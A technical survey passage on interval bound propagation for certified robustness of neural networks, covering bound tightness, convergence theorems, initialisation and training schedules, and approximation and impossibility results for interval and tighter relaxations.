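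Mao and colleagues checked how much this matters by computing the true τ with an exact solver on small three-layer convolutional networks. For MNIST networks trained at radius 0.05, the average relative error was below 0.5% at radii up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the local τ was within 0.3% of the true value for a network trained with PGD and about 1.2% too high for one trained with IBP. They attribute the small errors to how few neurons are unstable, typically only about 1%.

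The checks do not cover the largest radii in common use. On MNIST they stop at 0.1, well below 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they stop at 0.01, which covers 2/255 but not 8/255 (about 0.031). The paper mistakenly describes 0.01 as larger than 8/255.

### How training changes τ

In experiments, IBP training raises τ far more than the theorem guarantees. Mao and colleagues trained the small CIFAR-10 network at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. Under IBP training, τ rose with the radius until it reached 0.98, while PGD training barely changed τ.

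This changes how to read the tightness scores of Jovanović and colleagues, who did not measure them on networks trained with IBP. IBP training ends with a nearly tight bound, since at τ = 0.98 the IBP box is only about 2% wider than the smallest possible one. This helps explain how IBP can compete with tighter relaxations at large radii, but not why it beats them, since training on a tighter relaxation could also adapt the network to that relaxation.

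IBP also becomes much tighter for small state-space models after certified training. These models process text word by word and keep a fixed-size memory of earlier words. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) divided the loss of margin that IBP computes by the loss implied by the network's true sensitivity to very small changes. The inverse of this ratio is a form of τ for the margin between classes. The ratio ranged from 508 to 178,000 after ordinary training and from 1.65 to 2.01 after certified training.

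### Width and depth after training

The compression theorem suggests that IBP training should benefit from width. To test this, Mao and colleagues trained a standard seven-layer convolutional network at 0.5 to 16 times its usual width, on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. They measured the share of training images that IBP could certify, which indicates how well the network fits its training data. As width increased, this share rose steadily, although the gains became smaller, and τ gradually fell.

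Depth had a different effect. As networks grew from 3 to 13 layers, the share of training images certified rose up to seven layers and then dropped, while τ fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose. Mao and colleagues interpret the rise in τ as a sign of stronger regularisation. A deep network starts with an extremely low τ, so training has to restrict its weights heavily to make IBP usable, and the network then fits the data less well. The measurements are consistent with this explanation, but they don't rule out that very deep networks are harder to train with IBP for some other reason.

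On test images, the gains from width were small for the standard network. With IBP training, making it four times wider raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 98.10% to 98.23% at radius 0.1 and from 93.26% to 93.35% at 0.3, gains of 13 and 9 images out of 10,000. On CIFAR-10, doubling the width raised certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% at 2/255 but lowered it from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255. The paper's own figures for this last case contradict its statement that width improved certified accuracy in all settings.

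Width mattered much more in a fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers. Widening each layer from 100 to 400 neurons raised certified accuracy at radius 0.1 from 67.71% to 79.89%, even though IBP's bounds became less exact, with τ falling from 0.871 to 0.803.

### High tightness is not necessary

Comparing training methods gives the clearest evidence about whether a network needs a high τ. Mao and colleagues measured τ for five methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. COLT (Balunović and Vechev) uses no IBP bounds. IBP-R trains on adversarial examples and adds IBP bounds only as a weak regulariser. SABR applies IBP to a small box inside the allowed one, and the small box's size largely determines τ. Accuracies are in percent.

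| Training method | τ, 2/255 | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | τ, 8/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 | not given | 0.007 | 69.3 | not given |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

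At 2/255, COLT has a τ of 0.009, so the IBP box is about 110 times too wide. COLT's certified accuracy is still 9.4 points higher than that of IBP training, which has a τ of 0.803. High certified accuracy therefore does not require a high τ. A high τ only ensures that IBP can certify the network, and a more precise verifier can prove robustness where IBP cannot.

The order of these two methods reverses at 8/255, where IBP training leads COLT by 4.3 points. Clean accuracy, however, falls at every step down the table as τ rises, at both radii.

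A high τ is not sufficient for robustness either. A single-layer linear classifier always has τ = 1, because it has only one weight matrix and nothing can cancel. Its bounds are exact, but if its weights are large, a tiny change to the input can still change its prediction.

The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications, so differences in tuning or verification may affect the comparison. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) avoids this problem by training every method on the same seven-layer network, tuning each one systematically and using a single verifier. On MNIST at radius 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified training methods with a higher τ always had lower certified accuracy, and the best networks had a τ close to 0. At the larger radii of 0.3 and 8/255, there was no clear relationship, and networks with a similar τ could differ considerably in certified accuracy.

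These comparisons don't show that lowering τ improves a network, because the methods also differ in other ways. Adversarial training gives the lowest τ in the table above, but its networks are very hard to verify. In *CTBENCH*, the verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images for networks trained with PGD, even with 1,000 seconds per image. COLT and IBP-R have a τ at least eight times that of PGD, and Mao and colleagues suggest that a slight increase in τ may help certification.

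### What linear networks leave out

In a ReLU network, τ can also rise because neurons switch off, which cannot happen in a linear network. A neuron that is off contributes no paths, so there are fewer terms to cancel. In a random network with 500 hidden neurons, τ is about 0.056 if all of them are on but about 0.18 if only 50 are. A high τ after IBP training could therefore come from aligned signs, as in the linear theory, or from having few neurons on.

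IBP training systematically switches neurons off, and *CTBENCH* found mixed results on whether better methods switch off fewer. On MNIST at radius 0.1, two methods more accurate than IBP, MTL-IBP and TAPS (which uses IBP for the first layers and PGD for the rest), switched off more neurons than IBP did. At radius 0.3, they switched off fewer. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified training methods kept more neurons on at the larger radius. The measurements do not show how much of the rise in τ comes from inactive neurons and how much from the signs of the weights.

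Linear networks are also a misleading guide to how much accuracy a network must give up for exact bounds. With enough width, a linear network can have exact IBP bounds without changing the function it computes. This is not true of ReLU networks in general, since no ReLU network for |x| has exact IBP bounds on every box. How much accuracy a ReLU network must give up for tight bounds depends on which functions IBP can bound exactly, which the linear theory does not cover.

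## Convergence of interval training in proof and in practice

The theorem about τ gives the direction of a single training step, so it leaves open whether IBP training ever reaches a network that IBP can certify. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves that it does for a two-layer ReLU network, if the network is wide enough and the radius small enough. The permitted radius is far too small for practical use, but the proof helps explain why wide intervals make training difficult. In practice, researchers handle wide intervals by choosing the initial weights carefully, normalising each layer and raising the radius slowly.

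### The theorem

The network has d inputs, m hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵣ ReLU(wᵣ·x).

There are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and the answer is correct if y·f(x) is positive. For a given example, a neuron helps if y·aᵣ = 1 and hurts if y·aᵣ = −1. IBP's lower bound on y·f(x) is

u = (1/√m) × [ Σ ReLU(wᵣ·x − ε‖wᵣ‖₁) over helping neurons − Σ ReLU(wᵣ·x + ε‖wᵣ‖₁) over hurting neurons ],

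where ‖wᵣ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights. IBP certifies the example if u > 0. Training minimises the sum of ln(1 + exp(−u)) over the n training examples, which is the cross-entropy loss for two classes.

With probability at least 1 − δ, training reaches a point where IBP certifies every training example, under these conditions:

- Each aᵣ starts as +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. Only the first layer is trained, and its weights start as independent standard normal values.
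- Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and ε stays constant.
- Every input coordinate lies between ε and 1, and every input has length at least ξ > 0.
- No point in one example's box is a multiple of a point in another example's box.
- The radius is below a constant times δ²λ₀²/(d^2.5 n⁴).
- The width m is at least of order [d^1.5 n⁴ / (δ²λ₀² − Cεd^2.5 n⁴)]², where C is a constant.

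The number λ₀ measures how independently the network can adjust its bounds on different examples. The fourth condition makes λ₀ positive. The network has no bias terms, so it predicts the same class for an input and any positive multiple of it, and it could not fit both if their labels differed. The radius also has a second limit, of order δλ₀/(dn²) up to a logarithmic factor, but this limit is looser for all but tiny training sets.

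The printed theorem has n³ in the radius condition and a plus sign in the width condition, but the last step of the proof gives the forms above. The proof also omits a factor of up to about √d from how fast the weights can move, so the correct limits are even stricter.

### Why wide networks barely move

The proof adapts a standard argument about very wide networks. Each of the m neurons has an output weight of size 1/√m, so a change of about 1/√m in each neuron is enough to change the output by a fixed amount. The weights therefore stay closer to their initial values as the network gets wider.

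To use this, Wang and colleagues track an n × n matrix H. Its entry for examples i and j gives how strongly training on example j raises the bound u for example i. If the smallest eigenvalue of H stays positive, the loss keeps falling. The argument has three steps:

- In a wide network, H starts close to its average over random weights. The smallest eigenvalue of that average is λ₀, and the smallest eigenvalue of H itself is initially at least ¾λ₀.
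- If no neuron's weights move further than a small distance R, few neurons switch on or off. H then changes little, and its smallest eigenvalue stays above ½λ₀. The proof sets R to about 0.0065 ξδλ₀/(d^1.5 n²).
- If the network is wide enough and the radius small enough, IBP certifies every example before any neuron has moved that far.

Wang and colleagues state that the loss converges at a linear rate, meaning exponentially fast, but their proof does not establish this. It replaces a sum of squared slopes with a sum of slopes, which is larger because every slope lies between 0 and 1. With a single training example, u grows only like the logarithm of time t, so the loss falls like 1/t.

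The guarantee of zero training error still holds despite this mistake. As long as some example is uncertified, its loss is at least ln 2 and its slope at least ½, so the total loss falls at a rate of at least λ₀/8. Since the loss cannot become negative, IBP must certify all the examples at some moment before time 8L₀/λ₀, where L₀ is the initial loss. This bound is at most twice the time used in the original proof.

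### Where the intervals complicate the argument

In ordinary training, a neuron is on or off depending on the sign of w·x. In the IBP bound, it depends on the sign of w·x − ε‖w‖₁ or w·x + ε‖w‖₁, so the proof also has to control the size of the weights. The initial loss grows with the width of the network, which is a more serious difficulty.

At initialization, the neurons' contributions to the output mostly cancel, but the widths of their intervals add up, which is also why τ is low in a random network. On average, u starts about 0.4√m·dε below its value without perturbation. With d = 784 inputs, m = 10,000 hidden neurons and a radius of ε = 0.04, the difference is about 1,250.

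Extra width therefore stops helping. To close a gap proportional to √m·dε, each of the m neurons has to contribute a change proportional to dε, however large m is. If these changes move the weights further than R, the proof fails at any width, whereas the proof for ordinary training always works for a wide enough network. Mao and colleagues summarise the theorem as requiring sufficient width, but the limit on the radius is just as important.

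### How far the theorem reaches

Wang and colleagues tested IBP training on about 11,000 MNIST images of the digits 2 and 5. If every unspecified constant is 1, δ is close to 1, and λ₀ is d/2, roughly its largest possible value, the theorem applies to this task only for radii below 10⁻¹⁸ and requires a width of more than 10³⁰ neurons. The usual radii on MNIST are 0.1 to 0.4, while 10⁻¹⁸ is smaller than the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic for numbers near 1.

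These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so training could still succeed when they are not met. In the experiment, a two-layer network trained at a constant radius of 0.04 remained far from zero error even with 80,000 hidden neurons. At larger radii, the error rose to nearly 50%, no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues consider this consistent with their theorem, but the theorem does not cover such radii.

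The experiment also does not show that a radius of 0.04 is too large for IBP, because Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, certified 97.95% of MNIST test images in all ten classes at radius 0.1. They used a seven-layer convolutional network and raised the radius gradually, so either the architecture or the schedule could explain the difference.

The theorem covers only training examples, not test images. No comparable theorem seems to exist for CROWN or for IBP in deeper networks. The 2026 revision of Mao and colleagues' paper cites no other convergence result for IBP training. A similar proof for CROWN would have to handle the jumps that Jovanović and colleagues found even in small networks.

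*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves that when wide ReLU networks of any depth are trained adversarially, the loss on the attacks used in training comes close to, or falls below, the lowest worst-case loss available near the initial weights. The proof that this lowest loss is itself small requires a width exponential in the input dimension. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) proves convergence to a low worst-case loss with polynomial width.

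Gao and colleagues remark that their analysis can be extended to certified training, but give no proof. Wang and colleagues argue that such analyses do not apply to IBP, because the analyses need a specific perturbed input. IBP has none, since its bound can use different inputs for different neurons.

### Interval growth at initialisation

In deeper networks, intervals can grow at every layer. Shi and colleagues calculate how much wider the average interval becomes from one layer to the next. A linear layer with n inputs multiplies the average width by n times the average absolute weight. With random weights that are symmetric around zero, the ReLU before it halves the average width. The growth factor is therefore

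(n/2) × average |W|.

The output layer in the theorem has m inputs and weights of size 1/√m, which gives a growth factor of √m/2. This factor produces the √m in the initial gap.

Xavier initialisation, a common default, has a growth factor of ¼√n, which is 6 for a layer with 576 inputs and about 45 for one with 32,768. Across the hidden layers of the seven-layer network, the factors multiply to more than 100,000.

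Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the growth factor exactly 1. This keeps the intervals narrow but does not make IBP more accurate, because scaling the weights leaves τ unchanged.

The theorem helps explain why interval growth is harmful, but its proof would not work with this initialisation. Output weights of average size 2/m would give a growth factor of 1, which keeps the intervals stable. However, each neuron would then have so little influence on the output that it would have to move by an amount that does not shrink with width, even at ε = 0, and the proof depends on this movement shrinking.

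### Inactive neurons and normalisation

IBP training switches neurons off because a neuron that is off throughout the box has an interval of width zero after the ReLU, which tightens the bounds. But if too many neurons are off, the network has less capacity to classify. Shi and colleagues use two remedies in addition to the new initialisation.

Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each neuron's values using their mean and variance over the current batch. Shi and colleagues compute the mean and variance from the unperturbed inputs and apply the same shift and scale to the interval bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with their other changes in place, batch normalisation reduced the share of neurons that were always off from 90.6% to 75.9% and raised the share that were always on from 7.4% to 21.3%.

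They also add two penalties while the radius is rising. One applies if a layer's average interval is more than twice as wide as the input interval. The other applies if always-on and always-off neurons contribute very unequally to the mean or variance of a layer's values. Both penalties fade to zero as the radius reaches its target.

The theorem doesn't explain either remedy, because its proof requires that few neurons switch on or off during training. Shi and colleagues observe instead that almost all neurons start out unstable and most end up always on or always off.

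### Raising the radius slowly

Certified training usually starts with a warm-up on the ordinary loss, then a ramp-up during which the perturbation radius ε rises from 0 to its target. If the schedule is too short, IBP training can diverge or get stuck on a useless network. Older methods took 2,000 to 3,200 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10, and one version of CROWN-IBP spent 900 of its 2,000 epochs on the warm-up and ramp-up. The longer of Shi and colleagues' schedules takes 160 epochs, with one of warm-up, 80 of ramp-up and 79 at the target ε. In this schedule, ε grows exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up and linearly after that.

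At ε = 0, the theorem reduces to the result that ordinary training converges for any wide enough network. This is consistent with the practice of starting training at ε = 0, but it does not show that doing so makes later training easier. Wang and colleagues leave the effect of changing ε during training to future work.

Their proof method cannot explain a ramp-up to practical radii, because it requires the weights to stay near their initial values. If no neuron moves further than R, the bound u can rise by at most about √(dm)·R, but at the target radius it starts about 0.4√m·dε too low. Training can therefore succeed within this distance only if ε is below about 2.5R/√d, regardless of how the radius changes during training. A ramp-up that works at practical radii must move the weights further than the proof allows. Shi and colleagues suggest that a long ramp-up can be seen as a slow search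 for better initial weights for training at the full radius.

### Measured savings

Shi and colleagues' changes made much shorter schedules practical. The table compares results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The times are estimates, and the networks differ slightly between the long and short schedules.

| Method | Epochs | GPU-hours | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, long schedule | 3,200 | 45 | 31.6 |
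| CROWN-IBP, long schedule | 3,200 | 101 | 33.1 |
| CROWN-IBP, accelerated version | 2,000 | 58 | 33.4 |
| IBP, short schedule, full batch normalisation | 160 | 2.4 | 33.0 |
| Shi and colleagues | 160 | 2.6 | 34.4 |

The long schedules took 17 to 38 times as much compute as the full method, which was also more accurate. Nearly all the savings came from training for fewer epochs, since the penalties slightly increase the compute needed per epoch. Plain IBP with batch normalisation in every hidden layer already came close to the long CROWN-IBP runs.

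To separate the effects, Shi and colleagues trained the seven-layer network with different combinations of their changes, five times each. The table gives average certified accuracy in percent.

| Batch normalisation | New initialisation | Penalties | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | none | 29.8 | 30.6 |
| convolutional layers | no | none | 28.9 | 30.8 |
| all hidden layers | no | none | 30.1 | 33.0 |
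| all hidden layers | yes | none | 30.4 | 32.4 |
| all hidden layers | yes | interval width | 31.0 | 33.3 |
| all hidden layers | yes | neuron balance | 30.6 | 33.5 |
| all hidden layers | no | both | 30.7 | 33.7 |
| all hidden layers | yes | both | 31.2 | 34.4 |

In the longer runs, batch normalisation gave the largest gain, at 2.4 points. The new initialisation did not help on its own, but added about 0.8 points when both penalties were present. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initialisation may harm early training by making the outputs vary less. Its effect on interval width also mostly disappears by the fourth epoch. Still, large growth factors seem harmful. Kaiming initialisation, whose growth factors are more than twice those of Xavier, lowered plain IBP from 33.0% to 31.9%.

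Even with these changes, the full method gained 3.2 points from the longer ramp-up schedule. The changes have become standard, and in *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues use the initialisation, batch normalisation and a warm-up penalty for every IBP-based method. The best schedule is less settled, because *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* found that earlier work had often tuned its settings poorly.

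CROWN-IBP benefited less from the changes. Batch normalisation raised its certified accuracy from 32.0% to 33.1%, but the initialisation and penalties made no significant difference. Shi and colleagues point out that CROWN-IBP has tighter bounds and treats always-on neurons exactly, so training is less likely to switch neurons off.

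## Which functions interval bounds can certify

IBP can be exact for one network and loose for another that computes the same function, so whether it can certify a function depends on how tight the bounds must be and whether any network for that function has bounds that tight. Every continuous function has an approximating network whose IBP bounds are nearly exact, but far fewer functions have a network whose IBP bounds are exact on every box. Among continuous piecewise linear functions of one variable, only the monotone ones do.

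### Near-exact bounds for every continuous function

By the classical universal approximation theorem, neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a compact (closed and bounded) region as closely as desired. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves a version that also covers the bounds from IBP.

For every continuous function f on a compact region and every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network such that, on every box in the region,

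[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ IBP interval ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the smallest and largest values of f on the box. The IBP interval therefore extends at most δ too far at either end. Since a box can be a single point, the network's output is also within δ of f everywhere.

The main idea is to cut the function into thin horizontal slices, so that IBP's error in any one slice is at most the slice's height. A simple case is |x| on [−1, 1], cut into N slices of height h = 1/N:

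|x| = Σ min(h, ReLU(x − kh) + ReLU(−x − kh)), summing over k = 0, …, N − 1.

Each term is the part of |x| between the heights kh and (k + 1)h. Computing the minimum takes one more ReLU, because min(h, s) = h − ReLU(h − s).

With ten slices, h is 0.1 and the network has 30 ReLUs. On the box [−0.95, 0.95], the nine lower slices reach their full height of 0.1, and IBP bounds them correctly. In the top slice, each of the two inner ReLUs can reach 0.05, but not both at once. IBP adds the two maxima and gets 0.1, so its upper bound on the output is 1 instead of 0.95. The usual network for |x|, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), gets an upper bound of 1.9 on the same box. For the sliced network, IBP's lower bound is always exact, and its upper bound is at most h/2 too high because IBP can overestimate at most one slice on any box.

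For a general function, Baader and colleagues use slices of height δ/2 and a grid so fine that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points. They build the network from bumps, which are small networks that each equal 1 on one box of the grid and fall to 0 before the next grid points. For each slice, they add up the bumps for all boxes where f lies above the slice, and cap the sum at 1. They need bumps for large boxes as well as for single grid cells, because if an input box spans two cells, the IBP bounds allow both cells' bumps to be 0 at once, even though one of them is always 1.

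On a box where f ranges from l to u, IBP gets exactly 1 for slices well below l and exactly 0 for slices well above u. Slices in the middle take both values, so [0, 1] is correct for them. Only about two slices near each end can be wrong, and each adds an error of at most δ/2.

The theorem also covers classifiers if the function to approximate is each class's margin, meaning its score minus the highest score among the other classes. On a box where the classifier is robust, the correct class has a positive margin throughout and every other class has a negative one, so IBP can certify the box if δ is small enough. Therefore, for any trained network and any finite set of test inputs, a second network exists that makes the same predictions and that IBP can certify wherever a complete verifier could certify the original.

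### The cost of building such a network

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to activations called squashable. An activation is squashable if copies of it, scaled and added together or fed into one another, can form a non-decreasing function that levels off at two different heights. Sigmoid and tanh already have this shape. ReLU can form it as ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)), which is 0 up to x = −1 and 1 from x = 0 onwards. Multiplying the input by a large number makes the rise almost vertical, so it can mark the side of a box.

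This construction needs 4m + 2 ReLUs for one bump with m inputs, compared with 10m − 3 in the original. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that is 3,138 instead of 7,837. But both constructions can need exponentially many bumps. Even a grid with two cells per pixel contains 3⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10³⁷⁴.

Wang and colleagues also prove that no efficient construction exists in general, assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. They study the task of approximating a network's output range to within δ when its outputs lie between 0 and 1. For δ ≥ 1/2 this is trivial, because the answer "from 1/2 to 1/2" is always accurate enough. For any smaller δ, the task is both NP-hard and coNP-hard.

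The proof that approximating a network's range is NP-hard turns a logical formula into a network. If the formula can be satisfied, the network's maximum is above 1/2 + δ, and otherwise it is at most 1/2 − δ. An approximate range is therefore enough to decide whether the formula can be satisfied, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

If we could efficiently turn any network into one with near-exact IBP bounds, we could solve this problem, because running IBP once on the new network would give the range. Starting from an accurate and robust network therefore does not make the construction easy. Like other hardness results for verification, this one applies to worst-case networks. It concerns the computation needed to find the new network and gives no lower bound on its size.

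### Exact bounds for monotone functions

Some functions allow IBP to have no error. A ramp function is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. A network with one hidden layer can compute it as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). For this network on the box [0, 2], IBP subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 2] and gets [−1, 2], although the true range is [0, 1].

In their later work on expressivity, Baader and colleagues put the two ReLUs one after the other instead:

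1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

On [0, 2], the inner ReLU gives [0, 2]. Subtracting this from 1 gives [−1, 1], the outer ReLU cuts it to [0, 1], and the final subtraction gives [0, 1], which is exact. The inner ReLU removes everything below the ramp's lowest value, and the outer one removes everything above its highest. IBP is exact on every other box too, because each neuron has only one input and nothing can cancel. More generally, a step that rises from 0 at x₀ to β at x₁ is

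β − ReLU(β − (β/(x₁ − x₀)) × ReLU(x − x₀)).

Any non-decreasing piecewise linear function on an interval is a sum of such steps, with one step for each rising piece. Every step has its lowest value at the left end of a box and its highest at the right end. When IBP adds the lowest values, or the highest, it combines values that occur at the same input, so the sum is exact. Reversing the signs covers non-increasing functions. With two ReLUs per piece, IBP can thus bound every monotone piecewise linear function of one variable exactly.

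### Why no network for |x| is exact

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that this is impossible for |x|. The paper's general proof goes through a network's operations one at a time, but for |x| it is enough to follow a single midpoint through the network.

Suppose that a ReLU network computes |x|. Every value z inside the network depends on x. Let m(z) be the midpoint between the value of z at x = −1 and its value at x = 1. The claim is that if t is below 1 but close enough to it, IBP's interval for z on the box [−t, t] contains m(z). This holds at every stage:

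- The input has midpoint 0, which lies in every box [−t, t].
- A linear layer maps midpoints to midpoints. IBP allows the previous values to be anywhere in their intervals, including at all their midpoints at once, so the new interval contains the new midpoint.
- If a ReLU's outputs at −1 and 1 differ, its outputs at −t and t approach them as t approaches 1. The midpoint eventually lies between the outputs at −t and t, and IBP's interval contains both outputs and everything in between.
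- If a ReLU's outputs at −1 and 1 are equal, its inputs at those points are either equal or both at most 0. In either case, applying the ReLU to the midpoint of the inputs gives the common output. The input's interval contains its midpoint, so the output's interval contains the common output.

The network outputs 1 at both x = −1 and x = 1, so the midpoint of these outputs is 1. IBP's interval on some box [−t, t] with t < 1 therefore contains 1. But |x| is at most t on that box, so IBP is not exact.

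The same argument works for any function that takes the same value at two points and never takes that value between them. Every continuous function of one variable that goes both up and down has two such points. Together with the step construction, this shows that a ReLU network with exact IBP bounds can represent a piecewise linear function on an interval if and only if the function is monotone.

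Mirman and colleagues describe the obstacle as non-invertibility, meaning that different inputs give the same output. The abstract of the published version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (2022), states that non-invertible functions cannot be built so that interval analysis is precise everywhere. This is too broad, because constant functions and steps with flat ends are non-invertible, yet IBP can bound both exactly.

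The theorem also depends on the activation. A network with the absolute value as its activation could compute |x| with exact bounds using one neuron. Mirman and colleagues report that such activations did not make training or certification easier in preliminary experiments.

The approximation theorem is consistent with the impossibility of exact bounds because thinner slices make the error as small as desired but always leave an error on some box. With slices of height 0.1, the sliced network for |x| has an upper bound of 1 on the box [−0.95, 0.95]. With slices of height 0.01, the bound is exact on that box, but it is still 1 on [−0.995, 0.995].

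### Limits on classification

Mirman and colleagues apply their theorem to a data set of three points, −2, 0 and 2, labeled −1, +1 and −1. The sign of the network's output gives the class. Neighboring points are 2 apart, so a network with one hidden layer can be robust around each of them at every radius below 1. But there is no ReLU network for which IBP can prove this robustness at every radius below 1. Such a network would have to output 0 at both −1 and 1, where the class changes, so IBP's interval on some box strictly between them would contain 0.

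This limit applies only when one network has to work for all these radii. For any fixed radius ε < 1, four ReLUs are enough. Let s be the step that rises from 0 at ε to 1 at 2 − ε, and let the output be 1 − 2s(x) − 2s(−x). Both steps are constant on each of the three boxes, so IBP returns exactly +1 around 0 and −1 around the other two points.

Mirman and colleagues also prove a limit for networks with one hidden layer that holds at a fixed radius. They place points at 2, 4, 6, and so on, with alternating labels. IBP cannot certify any such network at radius α on all the points if there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of them, which is nine at α = 0.5. The output has to change direction at every point, and each neuron that helps to turn it stays active from there to one end of the row. Near the ends, the slopes of these neurons mostly cancel, but IBP adds their absolute values.

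The paper's result requires the output to be exactly −1 or +1 at each point, an important condition that its abstract omits. A classifier needs only the correct sign, which IBP can certify around any number of points with one hidden layer. At α = 0.5, the point at 2j gets its own neuron, ReLU(x − 2j + 1.5), and the output weights are −5, 25, −125 and so on. Each neuron outputs zero around all earlier points, and its weight is large enough to outweigh all the neurons before it. Around the point 4, for example, IBP gives −5 × [3, 4] + 25 × [1, 2] = [5, 35], which is positive, as it should be. However, the weights grow exponentially with the number of points. A second hidden layer avoids this growth by placing steps between the points, which give outputs of exactly −1 and +1.

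Mirman and colleagues argue that the limits they prove for interval bounds explain why provably robust networks are so much less accurate than ordinary ones. The argument is weak for certified training, which normally aims at one radius and needs bounds only tight enough to give the right class at that radius. The approximation theorem guarantees that a network with such bounds exists wherever a robust classifier does.

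### Networks that round their numbers

All these theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers in floating-point formats, which contain only finitely many values. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that exact bounds are possible in this setting too. For most common activations and any function, including |x| and discontinuous functions, there is a floating-point network whose IBP interval on every box with coordinates between −1 and 1 runs exactly from the smallest to the largest of the function's values, rounded to floating-point numbers.

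The proof that |x| cannot have exact bounds fails for floating-point numbers because it needs t to be arbitrarily close to 1, and there is a largest floating-point number below 1. In the sliced network, IBP makes errors only on boxes whose two ends both fall inside a slice, so it would make none if every possible input lay on the edge of a slice. Such a network would have to be very large, since the common 32-bit format has about a billion numbers between 0 and 1.

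Rounding also breaks parts of the earlier constructions. Baader, Mirman and Vechev build their bumps from a small network that computes the minimum of x and y from x + y and x − y. If x is 1 and y is 10⁻⁹, both x + y and x − y round to 1 in the 32-bit format, and the network returns 0 instead of 10⁻⁹. Other constructions need weights larger than the format can store. Hwang and colleagues therefore had to design a new network that limits rounding errors.

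A network without activations can compute only linear functions in exact arithmetic, but floating-point rounding makes its layers slightly non-linear. Hwang and colleagues prove that this non-linearity is enough to represent any rounded function with exact IBP bounds.

They also show that for every robust floating-point classifier, there is a network that makes the same predictions and that IBP can certify. Their version of IBP rounds as the network does, so its bounds cover what the computer actually calculates, which can differ slightly from the result in exact arithmetic.

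### Existence and training

A proof that a network exists does not show that training can find it. Baader, Mirman and Vechev provide no training method and leave open how large the network has to be and how hard it is to find with standard optimisation. The convergence theorem for two-layer networks guarantees that IBP training succeeds, but only at extremely small radii.

The networks in the proofs would be hard to train with gradient descent. With 784 inputs, each bump is flat except at its sides, where it falls from 1 to 0 within 1/4,096 of a grid cell. Small changes to the weights would leave the output unchanged at almost every training example, so the gradient would rarely be useful for improving the network.

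The approximation theorem also does little to explain the paradox of certified training. It holds for every relaxation that is never looser than IBP, such as the triangle relaxation or CROWN with its lower line fixed at 0. If networks can be arbitrarily large, all of these relaxations can certify close approximations of the same continuous functions, so the theorem does not show that IBP has any advantage over the others.

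Network size matters more once the architecture is fixed. Two ReLUs can compute |x|, but the sliced network needs 30 to keep IBP's error below about 0.05, and halving the error takes twice as many. In a network of limited size, neurons used to tighten the bounds are not available for fitting the data. Tight bounds may therefore reduce accuracy, but none of these theorems shows by how much for networks of practical size.

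## The limits of relaxations tighter than intervals

Among functions of one input, IBP can bound only monotone ones exactly. Tighter relaxations can bound more functions exactly, which might lead to better networks if tight bounds were easy to train on. Relaxations that treat each neuron separately can also bound convex functions of one input exactly, but none of them can exactly bound the maximum of two inputs. Relaxations that treat several neurons together can, but even the best of them cannot bound some deeper networks exactly. These limits do not by themselves restrict certified accuracy, because certifying a classifier requires much less than exact output ranges.

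### The single-neuron barrier

Salman and colleagues asked how tight bounds can get when a method relaxes each activation separately. Their framework covers every method that takes an interval for each neuron's input, then bounds the activation from below by a convex function and from above by a concave one. These methods include DeepZ, CROWN, CAP and the triangle relaxation, as well as similar relaxations for sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling layers.

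Some verifiers solve a dual problem instead, a second optimisation problem whose feasible values are all valid bounds on the first. Salman and colleagues prove that the best dual bound equals the best bound from the relaxation, even for the dual of the exact problem, so solving the dual cannot give a tighter bound. Their framework leaves out semidefinite relaxations, methods that relax several neurons jointly, and verifiers that split the problem into cases.

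For ReLU networks, the triangle relaxation gives the best bound in the framework, provided that the interval for every hidden neuron is also as tight as the relaxation allows. Salman and colleagues computed these intervals layer by layer. For each neuron, they solved two linear programs, one for each end of its interval, with the triangle constraints of all earlier layers. They then solved one more program per wrong class to bound the logit differences. The programs within a layer are independent, so the researchers ran them in parallel on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

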